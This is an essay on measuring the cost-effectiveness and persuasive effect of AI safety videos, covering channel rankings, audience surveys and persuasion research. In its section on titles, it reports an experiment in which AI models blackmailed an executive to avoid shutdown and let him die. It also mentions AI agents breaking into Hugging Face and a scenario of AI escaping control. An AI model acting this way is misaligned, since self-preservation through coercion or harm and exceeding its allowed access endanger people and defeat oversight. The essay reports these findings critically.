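- Abramovitch estimated that Robert Miles had spent the equivalent of $1 million to get about 32 million viewer-minutes. Miles thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants, and counted up to 144 million viewer-minutes once he included his videos for Computerphile. He calculated that the ranking understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen explained that the $1 million included income Miles had given up, and Miles's figure ignores what Computerphile spent.
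- The entry for FLI's podcast used 17 million views, which was the total for FLI's whole channel. Trazzi counted about a million for the podcast. Three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war accounted for some 12 million of the rest.

Chen was more confident in the relative rankings than in what one QAVM was worth. But errors of this size are much bigger than the gap between 150 and 300, so they can easily change the channels' rankings. Publishing early did at least lead the creators to supply better data.

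### Why Miles outranks Rational Animations per minute

Abramovitch rated the quality of Miles's audience at 12 and that of Rational Animations' audience at 4, after an informal poll in which everyone named Miles first. About 46 of the roughly 50 people he asked were at Mox or a regular social evening called Taco Tuesday, and the other four worked in AI safety. He admitted that this tilted the sample towards San Francisco and the AI safety community.

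Trazzi thought people named Miles because he was the first AI safety YouTuber and one of the few who show their face. Abramovitch answered that Miles's viewers, many of whom come from Computerphile, are the technically minded young people the field wants to recruit, and that 12 might be too low. This is a good argument if the aim is to recruit researchers, but not if it is to win votes, since a technical student's vote counts the same as anyone else's.

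Miles also benefits from being the standard for fidelity. No other channel scored above 0.5, so a minute of Miles's videos counts for at least six times as much as a minute of Rational Animations, before the alignment factor. But Rational Animations came eighth with or without the weights because, according to Abramovitch, it had spent more than all the other channels combined.

Trazzi also found an odd result for his own long videos, which Abramovitch rated one-sixtieth as highly as Miles's, even though Trazzi's second most popular video was an interview with Miles.

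### Minutes, views and the next dollar

The formula gives one person's hundredth minute the same weight as another person's first. Michael Dickens, a commenter, thought the first minute mattered far more, so he recalculated the ranking by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar, the AI 2027 film had 36, and Doom Debates came last with 1. The finding that short clips are poor value therefore depends largely on the decision to count minutes.

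Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a one-minute video. When a reader pressed him, he said he would choose five or six million people watching for an hour over 100 million watching for two minutes, but wasn't sure about four million. So he valued an hour of viewing at about 17 to 25 two-minute views, compared with 30 if all minutes counted equally. That is close enough to justify his shortcut for someone who shares his intuition, but he had no data to support that intuition.

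Creators' advertising earnings are a possible check. In Digiday's *How YouTube Shorts revenue compares to long-form video revenue for creators*, six creators reported earning less than $0.20 per thousand views of short videos and $3 to $6 for long ones. This gap supports Abramovitch less strongly than it appears to, because most of it may reflect how long people watch. If viewers watch the long videos for five minutes and the short ones for 30 seconds, creators earn $0.60 to $1.20 per thousand minutes from long videos and up to $0.40 from short ones. Advertisers are also paying to reach likely customers, who may have little in common with likely AI researchers.

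Trazzi's most viewed podcasts kept people for only 12% of their length on average, about a third of what Abramovitch's script assumed. A two-hour episode with 10,000 views would get 144,000 viewer-minutes at 12%, compared with about 400,000 under the script's assumption. Abramovitch had begun to estimate the share separately for different lengths but stopped when creators started sending real figures. He also counted only YouTube, which undercounts podcast audiences. Nathan Labenz told him that The Cognitive Revolution gets more engagement from audio.

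Some podcasters also buy views. Abramovitch didn't mind, because their costs include the advertising. This works when he has true watch times, but when he doesn't, his script could badly overrate a channel. He estimates that a promoted view costs $0.03 and lasts about 15 seconds. For an hour-long podcast, the script would count that view as 20 minutes, so a dollar would appear to buy 667 viewer-minutes when it bought about 8.

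A donor also needs to know what the next dollar will buy, but Abramovitch acknowledged that he had measured only the average. 80,000 Hours' first film, on AI 2027, got 525 viewer-minutes per dollar, and the second got 144. Dickens suggested trusting the average less for channels with few videos, which would have helped here because the first film was 80,000 Hours' only real release when Abramovitch scored the channel. The ranking also omits failed channels, so it is little help in judging how a new creator is likely to do.

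Shapira made the opposite complaint, arguing that a first-year score would make Nvidia look like a poor investment. He wanted Doom Debates to get credit for its possible growth. Abramovitch refused to include forecasts in the score because every creator would argue for their own forecast, though he thought funders should consider growth rates.

### A score for agreement

None of the factors measures whether a video is accurate. Suppose two videos have the same cost, audience, watch time and fidelity, but one tells viewers that scientists have proved AI will kill everyone unless governments pause it, while the other correctly explains why researchers disagree. An evaluator who wants a pause might give the first an alignment of 1 and the second 0.3, so the false video would score more than three times as high. Fidelity doesn't correct for this, because viewers can receive a false message intact.

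Abramovitch called alignment perhaps the most subjective factor and invited readers to copy his spreadsheet and enter their own values. This makes the bias easy to see, which is an advantage over a funder's private opinion. The bias remains, though, because donors who enter their own values will get a list that favours people who agree with them. Trazzi had put accuracy on an earlier list of criteria, then decided that the three factors captured much of that list. Those factors leave out accuracy, but an evaluator could add it back by asking experts, including some who doubt the risk, to score each video's claims separately.

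### Counting actions, or asking what people learned

In *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, Trazzi proposed counting actions instead of minutes. His formula multiplies views by the three quality factors, the share of viewers who do what the video asks, and two new factors for neglectedness and originality. He thinks that if someone watched *Writing Doom*, a short film with an original script by Suzy Shepherd, and five videos about AI 2027, the film would change their mind much more than the average AI 2027 video would. He also suspects that many people subscribe to all the AI safety channels, so adding up views would count the same people repeatedly.

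His formula gives a score of zero to any video without a call to action, even if it eventually inspires many careers. Trazzi acknowledged part of this problem, calling the approach "a bit short-sighted" because a career change can take years. He also suggested comparing creators only with others who do the same job, such as podcasters with podcasters. That avoids some impossible comparisons but gives donors no way to choose between the groups.

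Other critics wanted to know how videos affect viewers' thinking. The commenter lucia described a chain from money to a video, then to views, to changes in knowledge and behaviour, and finally to lower risk. QAVM covers the early links and includes only a guess at comprehension. Percy, who makes interactive films, pointed out that YouTube provides no data on whether anyone understood a video, and thought Abramovitch had really measured the cost of a view. Abramovitch agreed that he wanted viewers to think, change careers, protest or write to governments, and treated watch time as a proxy.

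Percy's solution is to put questions in the video. In his workshop on AI, the share of participants who ranked the AI revolution with the evolution of humans rose from about 10% at the start to about 40% at the end. This question has no agreed answer, so the change in opinion doesn't prove that anyone learned anything. Wilson's pilot, which measured concern about AI after a three-minute article, doesn't prove learning either. Percy's film about resuscitation provides better evidence, because researchers tested people's skills six months later and found them 29% better than after face-to-face training.

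A Berkeley economics student used Manifund to seek $14,800 for a study that would tie QAVM to what viewers understand. The plan had three parts:

1. Eight groups of ten people would watch AI safety videos together for 90 minutes, while the student recorded their comprehension and curiosity.
2. Three paid raters would score transcripts and comments from about 50 videos for accuracy and depth of reflection.
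3. Four experts would check the scoring rules, and the student would publish the data and a model linking them to YouTube's statistics.

The student had raised no money when the proposal was posted, and no results have appeared. The proposal called the main risks logistical, such as low turnout, but the design has more serious weaknesses. Eighty people who come to a Berkeley campus for $40 an hour are unlike people watching on their phones at home, and YouTube commenters aren't representative of viewers either. If each group watched only one or two videos, the student would have at most 16 videos to compare with YouTube's statistics. The plan also mentions no comparison group, so the study couldn't separate what viewers learned from what they already knew.

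A simpler test would estimate the cost of teaching one person one thing. Suppose a film costs $50,000 and 200,000 people watch it. Researchers recruit similar people, show the film to a random half, and a month later ask everyone to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off. If 40% of those who saw the film can explain this and 30% of the others can, the film has taught about 20,000 people, at $2.50 each. The true cost would probably be higher, because people in an experiment tend to watch to the end.

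## What audiences come to believe and do

Someone who learns why an AI might resist being switched off may not change in any other way. Or they may also come to think the danger is greater, support a new law, rank AI above other issues, or write to a politician. These changes don't always go together. A voter who knows nothing about how AI works can still support regulating it, and someone who expects extinction may do nothing about it.

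Most of the evidence concerns the estimates and policy views that people report within minutes of reading or hearing something. Researchers know much less about learning, salience and action, and have rarely checked a month later whether an effect lasted.

### What people learn

The best clue about learning comes from an experiment on a different subject. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) paid Americans to read several pages about AI and quizzed them after each article. They used the quiz only to exclude careless readers, but the scores give some idea of how well people follow this kind of material. Of the 100 people who read about catastrophic risks, 97 got at least seven of the nine questions right, compared with 84% of those who read about large language models, though the quizzes had different questions.

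Ordinary readers can therefore follow a written argument about catastrophic risk when someone pays them to finish it. We can't infer from this what a viewer who stops watching a film after nine minutes will remember the next day.

People can also become less alarmed as they learn more. The short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes lowered people's estimates of extinction risk, so a communicator who measures only concern would count it as a failure.

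### An evening at Harvard

The most detailed study of how a public event changes people's estimates comes from a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

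*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

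The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using each range's midpoint. This makes the change look larger than it was, because with ranges this wide, a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

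| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

One other person, who had heard nothing about it beforehand, also raised their estimate. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' increase wasn't just due to a lower starting point. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole sample, although an hour with one advocate is little reason to be more certain.

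The share who agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 poll that used the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed.

The audience was unusual even before Soares spoke. Their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though that survey didn't ask the researchers to assume that nobody would restrain the companies. People who thought the idea was ridiculous probably didn't attend. The study therefore shows how a talk affects people who are interested enough to attend, but it provides very little evidence about how it would affect the public.

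Forty of the 129 people who took the first survey didn't take the second, and those who found Soares unconvincing may have been more likely to drop out. If none of the 40 raised their estimates, the share of people who did falls from 33% to 22%.

It's hard to think of anything other than the event that could have changed so many answers in an hour, but without a control group we can't tell why they changed. Some people may have given a higher number out of politeness to a speaker who wanted one. Newcomers may have found the argument strong, or they may move towards whichever expert they hear first. Kestin and Soares could separate these explanations by randomly assigning half of a similar audience to an equally long talk by a sceptic. If those newcomers moved 12 points the other way, the Harvard result would be evidence of how easily newcomers change their minds rather than of how good the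 argument is.

Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the study provides little evidence that the event made experts less worried. This result fits other evidence that people who know the field are hard to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read articles about safety and mostly liked them, but their concern rose so slightly that the increase could have been due to chance.

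### Alarming articles and vivid stories

Hou and colleagues tested whether describing AI systems in human terms misleads the public, as critics often complain, by rewriting neutral articles in two versions. For instance, they wrote in one version that nobody fully understands how language models "think", and in the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Among the 718 readers of these articles who passed a quiz, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the last. Years of hearing such language could still have an effect that one reading doesn't.

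The content of an article mattered more. Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks and serious social harms. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI, the concern that most AI safety communicators want to spread.

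The result for society is the most reliable of the three because the researchers asked the same question before and after. For safety testing and loss of control, they asked one set of questions before and a different set after, always in that order, so part of any change could come from the questions. Readers of the neutral articles answered the same two sets, so comparing the Doomsday readers with them would be a better test than Hou and colleagues' before-and-after comparison.

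According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, people's concern about AI risks rose significantly more after they read a story about one victim than after they read one that gave numbers for the whole problem. For her honours thesis, Tabi Ward asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to read one short story about a risk such as a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon that AI helped to design. Concern rose after every story. The most compelling one, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one that didn't come from a real news report, which is awkward for anyone who wants to be both effective and accurate. One reader replied that concern is a good measure only if people have also understood something true.

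Experiments don't show a large advantage for video over text. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) found that people were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they watched a political video of it than when they read a transcript, but the video was only slightly more persuasive. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video about international relations with three written versions, and the video did not produce the strongest emotional response. Video's main advantage may be that people choose to watch it, which an experiment can't measure if it pays everyone to finish.

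Randomised tests of films about AI are rare. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* is one, registered for June 2026 with three video conditions, but it concerns jobs, incomes and redistribution. It does include one real choice, whether participants sign up to learn new skills.

### When fear leads to action

Trippenbach and colleagues attributed the poor performance of extinction messages partly to people's reluctance to think about death. Their explanation relied on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing views. One of the theory's classic experiments did not replicate when 21 laboratories repeated it, so the theory is a weak basis for advice about AI.

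A direct test also found little sign of this kind of rejection. An Oxford master's student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI catastrophe. One was frightening, one focused on hopeful efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who gave it the lowest rating was about two thirds smaller than in the control group.

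Fear did not have the same advantage for every outcome:

- All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. People were more supportive if they thought regulation would work.
- The frightening article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.
- The frightening and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to read or talk more about the subject.

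The student wrote only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the articles could explain the differences. Nobody checked whether the participants went on to read or talk about AI.

Psychologists have studied fear far more thoroughly in health campaigns. In a model that Kim Witte proposed in 1992, a frightened person considers whether anything would reduce the danger and whether they are able to do it. If they believe both, they try to deal with the danger. If not, they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

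A 1965 experiment at Yale shows how practical instructions can help people act on a warning. Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave students either a very frightening booklet about tetanus or a milder one. The amount of fear made little difference to whether students got vaccinated. But some students also received a map showing the health centre and suggestions for planning a visit, and 28% of them got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who received only a booklet.

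Later reviews agree that frightening messages should give people something to do, but disagree about the danger of leaving that out. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined results from more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages generally worked, especially when they explained how to avoid the harm. They found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) looked only at experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and found that threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to act.

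Both reviews are hard to apply to AI, because one email to a lawmaker does almost nothing to protect its sender from extinction, whereas a vaccination protects the person who gets it. A frightening video therefore has to convince viewers that many other people will act too. Viewers at home can also swipe past a message, which participants in an experiment can't do.

### Support for rules

In summer 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to register their reactions as they heard a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) lists six measures that participants supported:

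- government testing of AI systems for risks
- compulsory reporting of worrying incidents
- a way to switch AI off in a crisis
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- state safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for local people over data centres

Participants in the first round supported these rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners for the rules may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could kill everybody. This doesn't apply to a prohibition on superintelligence, which makes little sense to someone who doesn't think superintelligence is dangerous.

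Even supporters had doubts. Conservatives accepted specific measures but disliked the general idea of "more regulation", and some men worried that China would face no limits. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules. Focus groups are good at revealing objections like these, but their participants are too few and too carefully chosen to show what share of the public holds them.

Making a danger feel personal does not reliably change what people want the government to do. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), some participants wrote a story with an AI system's help about how a policy problem would affect their own lives, while others read an expert's story. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

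Writing the personal story made both problems feel closer by about the same amount, but it changed policy views much more for satellites than for science funding. It moved the average writer to roughly the 70th percentile of those who had read the expert's story for satellites, and to about the 56th for science funding. People who knew less about science funding changed more, as the newcomers at Harvard did.

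Researchers who study persuasion often choose obscure subjects because debate and polarisation make messages less effective. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), for example, used policies that few people discussed and that didn't divide the parties. AI risk fitted that description for years. As it becomes a normal political issue, messages will probably change fewer minds than the early experiments suggest.

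### More viewers or better arguments

An organisation with a fixed budget can try to make its message more convincing or show it to more people. Research on political messages mostly favours reaching more people. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 campaign advertisements on about 34,000 Americans. The average advertisement changed a candidate's rating by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little with the message, the sender or the audience.

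Skill matters more in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain chat by text about a political proposal, usually for about 14 minutes. The researchers compared them with people who chatted about something neutral:

| Who did the persuading | Increase in agreement, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
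| The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions and had eight paid hours to prepare, had less than twice the effect of ordinary people (under 9.4, compared with 4.7). By this measure, an average speaker who reaches 200,000 people produces more total change than a debater who reaches 100,000. Creators' audiences differ in size by far more than a factor of two.

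This comparison has limits because a better speaker may also attract a bigger audience, and extra viewers may already agree or leave after ten seconds. An organisation can also test its messages cheaply. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 campaign advertisements and found small but useful differences in persuasiveness, which experts' usual theories didn't predict well.

How long an effect lasts matters too. In a 2006 experiment, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied where and when a candidate for governor of Texas advertised on television. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. By contrast, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation about transgender people reduced prejudice for at least three months. Nobody knows whether the effect of a 40-minute film about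 AI lasts more like that of the advertisements or that of the conversation.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

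According to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, the tweet got more than 170 million views on X. Coxon gave interviews to CNN, CBS and Fox News, and a celebrity news site asked Matt Damon about human extinction.

People with more senior jobs had said much the same before, to far smaller audiences. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared the view counts. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views on X, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. The differences between the three posts can't plausibly explain why one got 170 times as many views as another.

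Lichtenberg offers two better explanations. The first is that Americans had turned against data centres during 2026, so many were ready to hear criticism of AI companies. The second is that attention attracts more attention. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it more. A cascade can spread a false claim as easily as a true one, so 170 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right.

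After the jump in salience that David Shor measured that week, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues, up from 29th in an earlier ranking by his polling firm, Blue Rose Research (2026). The firm works for Democrats, and *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, dismissed the firm's earlier AI report as party messaging because the report's last slide identified the language about AI that most increased support for Democrats. That is a good reason to be careful with the firm's tests of campaign language, but a weaker reason to doubt the ranking, since a firm trying to exaggerate the issue would be unlikely to have put it 29th.

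A dispute followed over whether Coxon had acted alone. According to Asianet Newsable, an investigation by Pirate Wires, a publication about Silicon Valley, found that the communications firm DEY. helped to arrange Coxon's media appearances. The firm has worked with Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI. Pirate Wires cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September, the day after he resigned. Coxon answered "Not at all" when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires.

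If the firm was already helping when Coxon gave that answer, he misled the audience. But an email from the day after the post doesn't show that anyone helped him write or plan it, since the firm could easily have offered its services once the post was spreading. Booking television interviews can explain at most a small part of the post's views on X. The report is relevant to Coxon's honesty about his campaign, but not to whether AI companies are behaving dangerously.

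### Separating messages from events

The jump in salience that week can't be credited to Coxon's post alone, because the post came in the middle of a great deal of other news:

- In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.
- Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a coordinated slowdown, as RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reported.
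- On the day he resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.
- Worry about jobs was rising as well. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported in September that 27% of American workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier.

Concrete incidents had raised interest before. Trippenbach and colleagues found that hardly anyone searched Google for "AI regulation" after the 2023 extinction statement or the first international AI safety summit, but that searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

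The Engagious focus groups suggest that describing a real incident can make a message about AI risk more convincing. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, and participants who might have dismissed catastrophe as science fiction began to take it seriously. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the break-in may not fully explain the difference.

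Most of these participants had not heard of the break-in before the moderator described it, so it could not have persuaded them until then. Earlier warnings hadn't persuaded many of them without an incident to point to. Suppose a warning alone would raise concern by two points, news of the break-in alone by three, and both together by fifteen. Ten of those points come from the combination, so they can't be attributed to either the communicators or the event alone.

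A campaign could still measure its own effect. ControlAI or 80,000 Hours could promote a film in 20 randomly chosen cities and survey people there and in 20 others. National news would affect both groups, so a lasting difference between them would probably come from the film.

### Worried, but about other things first

Even after Coxon's post, many more voters were concerned about AI than considered it a priority. In Shor's September polling, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI was well down their list of priorities. In late October, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

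A poll for The Argument, a political magazine, found the same gap within individuals. A quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct but didn't rank AI as an important issue, and only 6% put AI among their top two. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives.

This can be rational. Someone may give extinction a 5% chance, see nothing they can do about it, and care more about a hospital bill due on Friday. It is also easier to agree in a survey that AI is dangerous than to rank it above healthcare, because ranking requires giving healthcare a lower priority.

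Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that large majorities already want more careful AI development but don't care about it enough. This matters to campaigners because politicians can ignore an opinion that won't affect anyone's vote. If he is right, a video that gets people who are already worried to act will achieve more than another one that persuades viewers AI is risky.

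### What viewers do when asked

In November 2026 Wiblin published a list of projects for people who can't change jobs. He suggested talking candidly with friends and colleagues about the danger, posting about it repeatedly on social media, and writing to, calling or visiting elected representatives. Each suggestion relies on a different assumption about how opinion changes.

Talking to friends is the best-supported way of changing minds, given the evidence on trusted messengers and the lasting effects of some conversations, but it is nearly impossible for an organisation to count these conversations.

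Wiblin recommends posting because he believes somebody is paying for automated accounts that make opposition to AI regulation look more popular than it is. Real people stating their own views would give a more accurate picture of public opinion. But if an organisation asks thousands of its supporters to post repeatedly, journalists who scan X may overestimate how much everyone else cares.

Contacting politicians is the easiest audience action to measure, and counts of emails, like those for ControlAI and Siliconversations, are better evidence than a survey about intentions. The counts don't show how many people would have written without being asked, though that number was probably small for a subject as unfamiliar as superintelligence.

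Experiments suggest that messages to legislators can influence their votes. Daniel Bergan (2009) arranged for an advocacy group's supporters to email randomly chosen New Hampshire legislators about a smoke-free workplace bill, and those legislators became more likely to vote for it. In Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) found that phone calls from constituents made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill. The effect on AI laws is likely to be smaller, because state legislators get less mail than members of Congress and neither bill threatened an industry as rich as AI.

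After Coxon's post, lawmakers started asking for meetings. Soares said that when he arrived for an appointment with one member of Congress, at least six came through the room, asking how much time was left and what to do. Reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had already worried one representative, Greg Casar. The book had not made AI a leading national issue, but Casar understood its argument by the time the break-in and the resignation gave his colleagues a reason to ask about it.

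## How persuasion can push out evidence

Communicators can mislead an audience without lying. They try several ways of making a point and keep the one that gets the strongest response. After enough rounds of this, the audience's confidence may have little to do with how strong the evidence is. Most people get only a title, a clip or ten minutes of a film, in whatever form its makers found would hold attention. Greg Casar, by contrast, had read a whole book before his colleagues started asking about AI risk.

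One way to check whether a video persuades through evidence is to imagine that the evidence were weaker. Suppose a video describes an experiment that found some alarming behaviour in 80% of trials. If the figure had been 5%, a good account of the experiment would leave viewers less worried. If the video would have had the same title and music and worried viewers just as much, their worry doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence. This can be true even when every sentence in the video is accurate and the viewers are right to worry.

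### Methods that work as well for false claims

Scott Alexander described this problem in a 2017 essay, and LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* reproduces the main passages. He calls violence and rhetoric symmetric weapons because they work as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. Martin Luther King and Hitler, for example, both made persuasive emotional appeals. An asymmetric weapon, such as logical debate, works better for the side that is right, because under ideal conditions debate favours whoever has the better evidence.

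Suppose 100 campaigns each reach 1,000 people, and half of the campaigns make true claims while the other half make false ones. If a stirring soundtrack convinces 30% of people whether or not the claim is true, 15,000 end up with a true belief and 15,000 with a false one, so being convinced is no evidence that they are right. If a demonstration that viewers can check convinces 30% when the claim is true and 10% when it is false, 15,000 end up with a true belief and 5,000 with a false one, so three quarters of the people it convinces are right.

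Methods of persuasion vary in how asymmetric they are, meaning how much better they work for true claims than for false ones. Robert Miles's explanation of the robot with a stop button is fairly asymmetric because viewers can test each step, although they could test a clever false argument the same way and miss the flaw.

Some methods of persuasion favour the side that is wrong. In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander doubts that reasoned debate always helps the truth. Villagers may soak a poisonous root for days because their ancestors did, without knowing why, and lose the argument to a newcomer who sees no point in it. Frightening titles may also favour the wrong side, because a creator who doesn't care about accuracy can use any frightening word, while an honest creator can use only those that the research supports.

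### "Murder" in the title

Drew Spartz looked for support in the research before he changed "blackmail" to "murder". The detail he found matches an experiment in *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 paper from Anthropic. The researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at invented firms, gave them ways to cause harm, and watched what they did.

In the blackmail test, the model learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a more extreme test, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. An automatic alert would have called the emergency services, but the model could cancel it, which its instructions said was for false alarms. Most of the models were willing to cancel the alert and let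 the executive die.

"Murder" is a fair word for what the models chose to do in that story. But someone who sees only the title won't learn that the executive was fictional, that the researchers had deliberately removed most of the easy alternatives, or that Anthropic said it had seen no behaviour of this kind in real use.

Spartz has a good defence. By his own account, the new title brought 10 million views, while the cautious first one had informed hardly anyone. The first title also arguably undersold the paper, because letting someone die is a more serious finding than blackmail. A title has room for only about ten words, so the explanation has to go in the video.

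Still, the title fails the check with weaker evidence, because it would have fitted just as well if a single model had cancelled the alert once in a hundred trials. Adding "in a test" would have prevented the worst misunderstanding. Spartz could run an ordinary A/B test to find out whether those words would have reduced views by a few thousand or several million, but he has published no such result.

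### What the AI 2027 film left out

The 80,000 Hours film about AI 2027 runs for more than half an hour, so it has plenty of room for qualifications that wouldn't fit in a title. It retells a scenario in which an American company automates its own research, builds superintelligence by the end of 2027 and loses control of it. According to Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, a machine transcript of the film, the host says near the start that the scenario "predicts the extinction of the human race unless we make different choices". The film later presents the ending in which everyone dies as the authors' best guess.

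The authors were less sure than that, including about the date. When the scenario came out, none of them had 2027 as a median, the date by which they thought AGI was as likely as not. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, called it something like "an 80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, meaning that things would probably go more slowly. The team kept 2027 because the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, still thought it was the most likely single year, and because changing it "would be annoying".

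The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives after 2029.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the nonprofit behind the scenario, lists the medians of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland:

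| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as work on the scenario began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when the scenario came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025, around the film's release | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The transcript of the film contains none of these dates. It does include a critic who guesses "more like 2031". Viewers would naturally take this as a challenge to the authors, but it was Lifland's own median in April, and by July he expected AGI two years later than the critic's date. (The critic may have had a slightly different milestone in mind.)

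The authors were also unsure about extinction. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and said many of his co-authors had been close to 50%. He thought an AI that controlled the world could keep people alive using very few of its resources, and might care about them a little. The film doesn't give viewers any estimate of the chance of extinction.

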